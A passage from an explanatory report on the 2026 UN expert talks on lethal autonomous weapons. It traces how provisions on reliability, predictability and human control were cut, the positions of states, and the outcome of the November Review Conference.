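The July draft also specified how people should exercise control. Human Rights Watch listed oversight by a responsible chain of command, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and assurances that only a human could change its targets or mission. Armies would also have had to restrict factors such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. These limits made the difference between the quiet road and the busy one in the invented example of the recogniser.

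On 3 September the chair presented a shorter version, recorded in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Armenia regretted that the new version did not cover the transfer of weapons or the risk of their ending up in the wrong hands. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further deletions.

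There were further deletions. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on 4 September that opposition from the US and Russia had put any agreement in doubt. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is dated 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

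Accounts of those hours come mainly from a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026) relays it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. In a closed session, without UN cameras or civil society observers, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many as other delegations had diplomats. The two countries proposed changes so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), one of the provisions they forced out required people to review targets selected by AI.

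Human Rights Watch compared the result with what states had discussed. The final text kept the definition, the requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It lost the following:

- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- the references to design and development;
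- the wider scope, which had covered all applicable international law and now covers only IHL.

### What the cuts affect

The proposed rules move most clearly away from the view that the main problem is performance, though they still partly reflect it. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures on risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. An army could hardly meet that requirement without testing the weapon. But it no longer has an agreed list of qualities to test for, and two governments could disagree completely about how much understanding is enough.

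The cuts also weaken human control. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that leads the campaign for a treaty, argues that people need to understand a weapon's effects to control it meaningfully, and that this depends partly on the weapon being predictable and reliable. This seems right, because a commander who doesn't know how often a weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones can't judge whether to send it down a busy road, even if the rules require her to.

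After the adoption, Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements. So the text still requires control and human judgement but has less about what armies must do to achieve them.

Design and development matter because people decide much of what a weapon will do at that stage, and can build in flaws like the Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles. The elements still provide for legal reviews of new weapons, which may catch some such flaws.

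The narrower scope mainly affects policing. Human rights law still applies to a police force that buys an autonomous weapon, but these elements would add no further rules.

None of this shows that most states wanted the cuts. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that every state must accept all the language in the final report, so provisions that delegates have discussed at length often disappear on the last night. The chair had said that some delegations did not regard predictability and the other terms in that passage as agreed terms in IHL, or as having a shared meaning. A state can object on those grounds and still want its own weapons to be reliable.

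### Is new law needed?

Governments that want a treaty differ from those that don't mainly over whether existing law is enough.

The ICRC said the chair's July draft needed additions so that it would not merely restate international humanitarian law. Before the September session, it proposed adding its ban on autonomous weapons that target people and its rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The chair's December 2025 draft had included that limit, but he had removed it by July. The ICRC was still willing to start treaty negotiations from the July draft.

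Austria told the UN preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It said the agreed elements fell well below its expectations but were a solid basis for a treaty. It also said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Switzerland also wants a binding agreement and would accept one that combined binding and non-binding parts. South Africa wants negotiations too, but doesn't want to move them to another forum. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states supported negotiations after the September session, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

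Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing case for extra restrictions, and believes these weapons can reduce the harm war does. It says human control is an important way of ensuring that armies follow the law, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. Russia can therefore endorse "human control" while rejecting almost any rule that would define it. This position is consistent, but it makes the term of little use to anyone outside the government concerned.

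The United States has argued that IHL doesn't require a fixed standard of human control and that such a standard could needlessly restrict lawful military capabilities. After the adoption, it praised the definition and the passages on control and human judgement, and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year. It wants to work out in more detail how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily share how they are implementing them. This could add usefully to the scarce information about how armies use these weapons, although governments would choose what to reveal.

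Türkiye, which exports armed drones, was the most explicit about how little it was conceding. In a statement on the last day, recorded in the UN transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It took each "must" in the text to refer only to duties a state already had, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that the GGE's work should not form the basis of a binding agreement.

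India, by contrast, welcomed the elements as a strong foundation but wanted more deliberation before any next step. It also warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research.

### The American directive

The United States already holds its own weapons to some of the requirements dropped from the GGE's text. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never set a fixed level because it thinks the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

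The Directive is more specific about performance. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. Designers must minimize the likelihood and consequences of failures. Weapons that use AI must also meet the department's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons, such as supervised guns that defend bases and ships against missiles, don't need this approval, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

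The Directive therefore treats autonomous weapons largely as a problem of performance and management. A Harpy could satisfy the Directive if it tested well and the required officials approved it. The Directive also doesn't ban weapons that target people.

An American diplomat could consistently defend these standards at home and oppose them in Geneva, because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own rules and may doubt that rivals would follow an international version. But the diplomat would struggle to argue that nobody knows what "reliable" means for a weapon when the Pentagon has been testing for it. According to Tan, by late September the government had not published the update that the White House ordered in June, so it was unclear how much of the standards would remain.

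### The Review Conference

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

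Early on Saturday 21 November the conference gave the GGE two more years to work on an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop". The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

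The mandate covers the application and implementation of IHL with regard to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". A government that thought existing law was sufficient and only needed explaining would probably describe the task this way. A ban on targeting people could still be included under the other measures, although any state could block it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again asked for bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that directly target people.

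Treaty supporters were in the majority. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The larger figure is weaker evidence of support for a treaty than it looks, because a state can support an "instrument" while hoping it won't be binding.

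These states could negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated it outside the CCW after talks there produced only restrictions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might bind mostly countries that don't build them, although it could still make the weapons less respectable to buy or sell.

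### Agreement on a definition

In September, every party accepted a definition based on a machine selecting and attacking targets. This consensus does not support the handover claim, because a definition only establishes what the rules cover, not what causes the risk. Similarly, a food-hygiene law has to define a restaurant, but that definition does not explain why diners fall ill.

The duties are better evidence of what the drafters thought was dangerous, and most of the duties in the elements would make sense for any weapon. For example, armies should also review the legality of a new artillery shell, avoid using it indiscriminately and hold people accountable for misusing it. Only the requirement for control and human judgement directly addresses handing the use of force to machines, and Russia and Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that it changed nothing.

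Governments also agreed to the same words for opposite reasons. Austria regards the elements as the start of a treaty, while Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they would not lead to one. States can accept the same text without agreeing on what the problem is, particularly if the text commits them to nothing.

The elements' omissions are no better a guide to where the danger lies. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, and the GGE's subject was lethal autonomous weapons. These limits left diplomats little room to address police robots, software that drafts target lists for officers, or governments that start wars because few of their own soldiers will die. The text could therefore omit these dangers even if they were larger than the ones it covers.

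The agreement does give some support to the rule-making version of the claim, which holds that the handover is the best place to set rules regardless of what causes the harm. Governments with very different armies and legal views spent more than a decade looking for something they could all define, and settled on what the machine does without a person. They could not agree on how reliable a weapon should be or whether it may look for people. This suggests that the handover is comparatively easy to write into a rule, but the elements are not binding, so they provide no evidence about whether states would obey such a rule.
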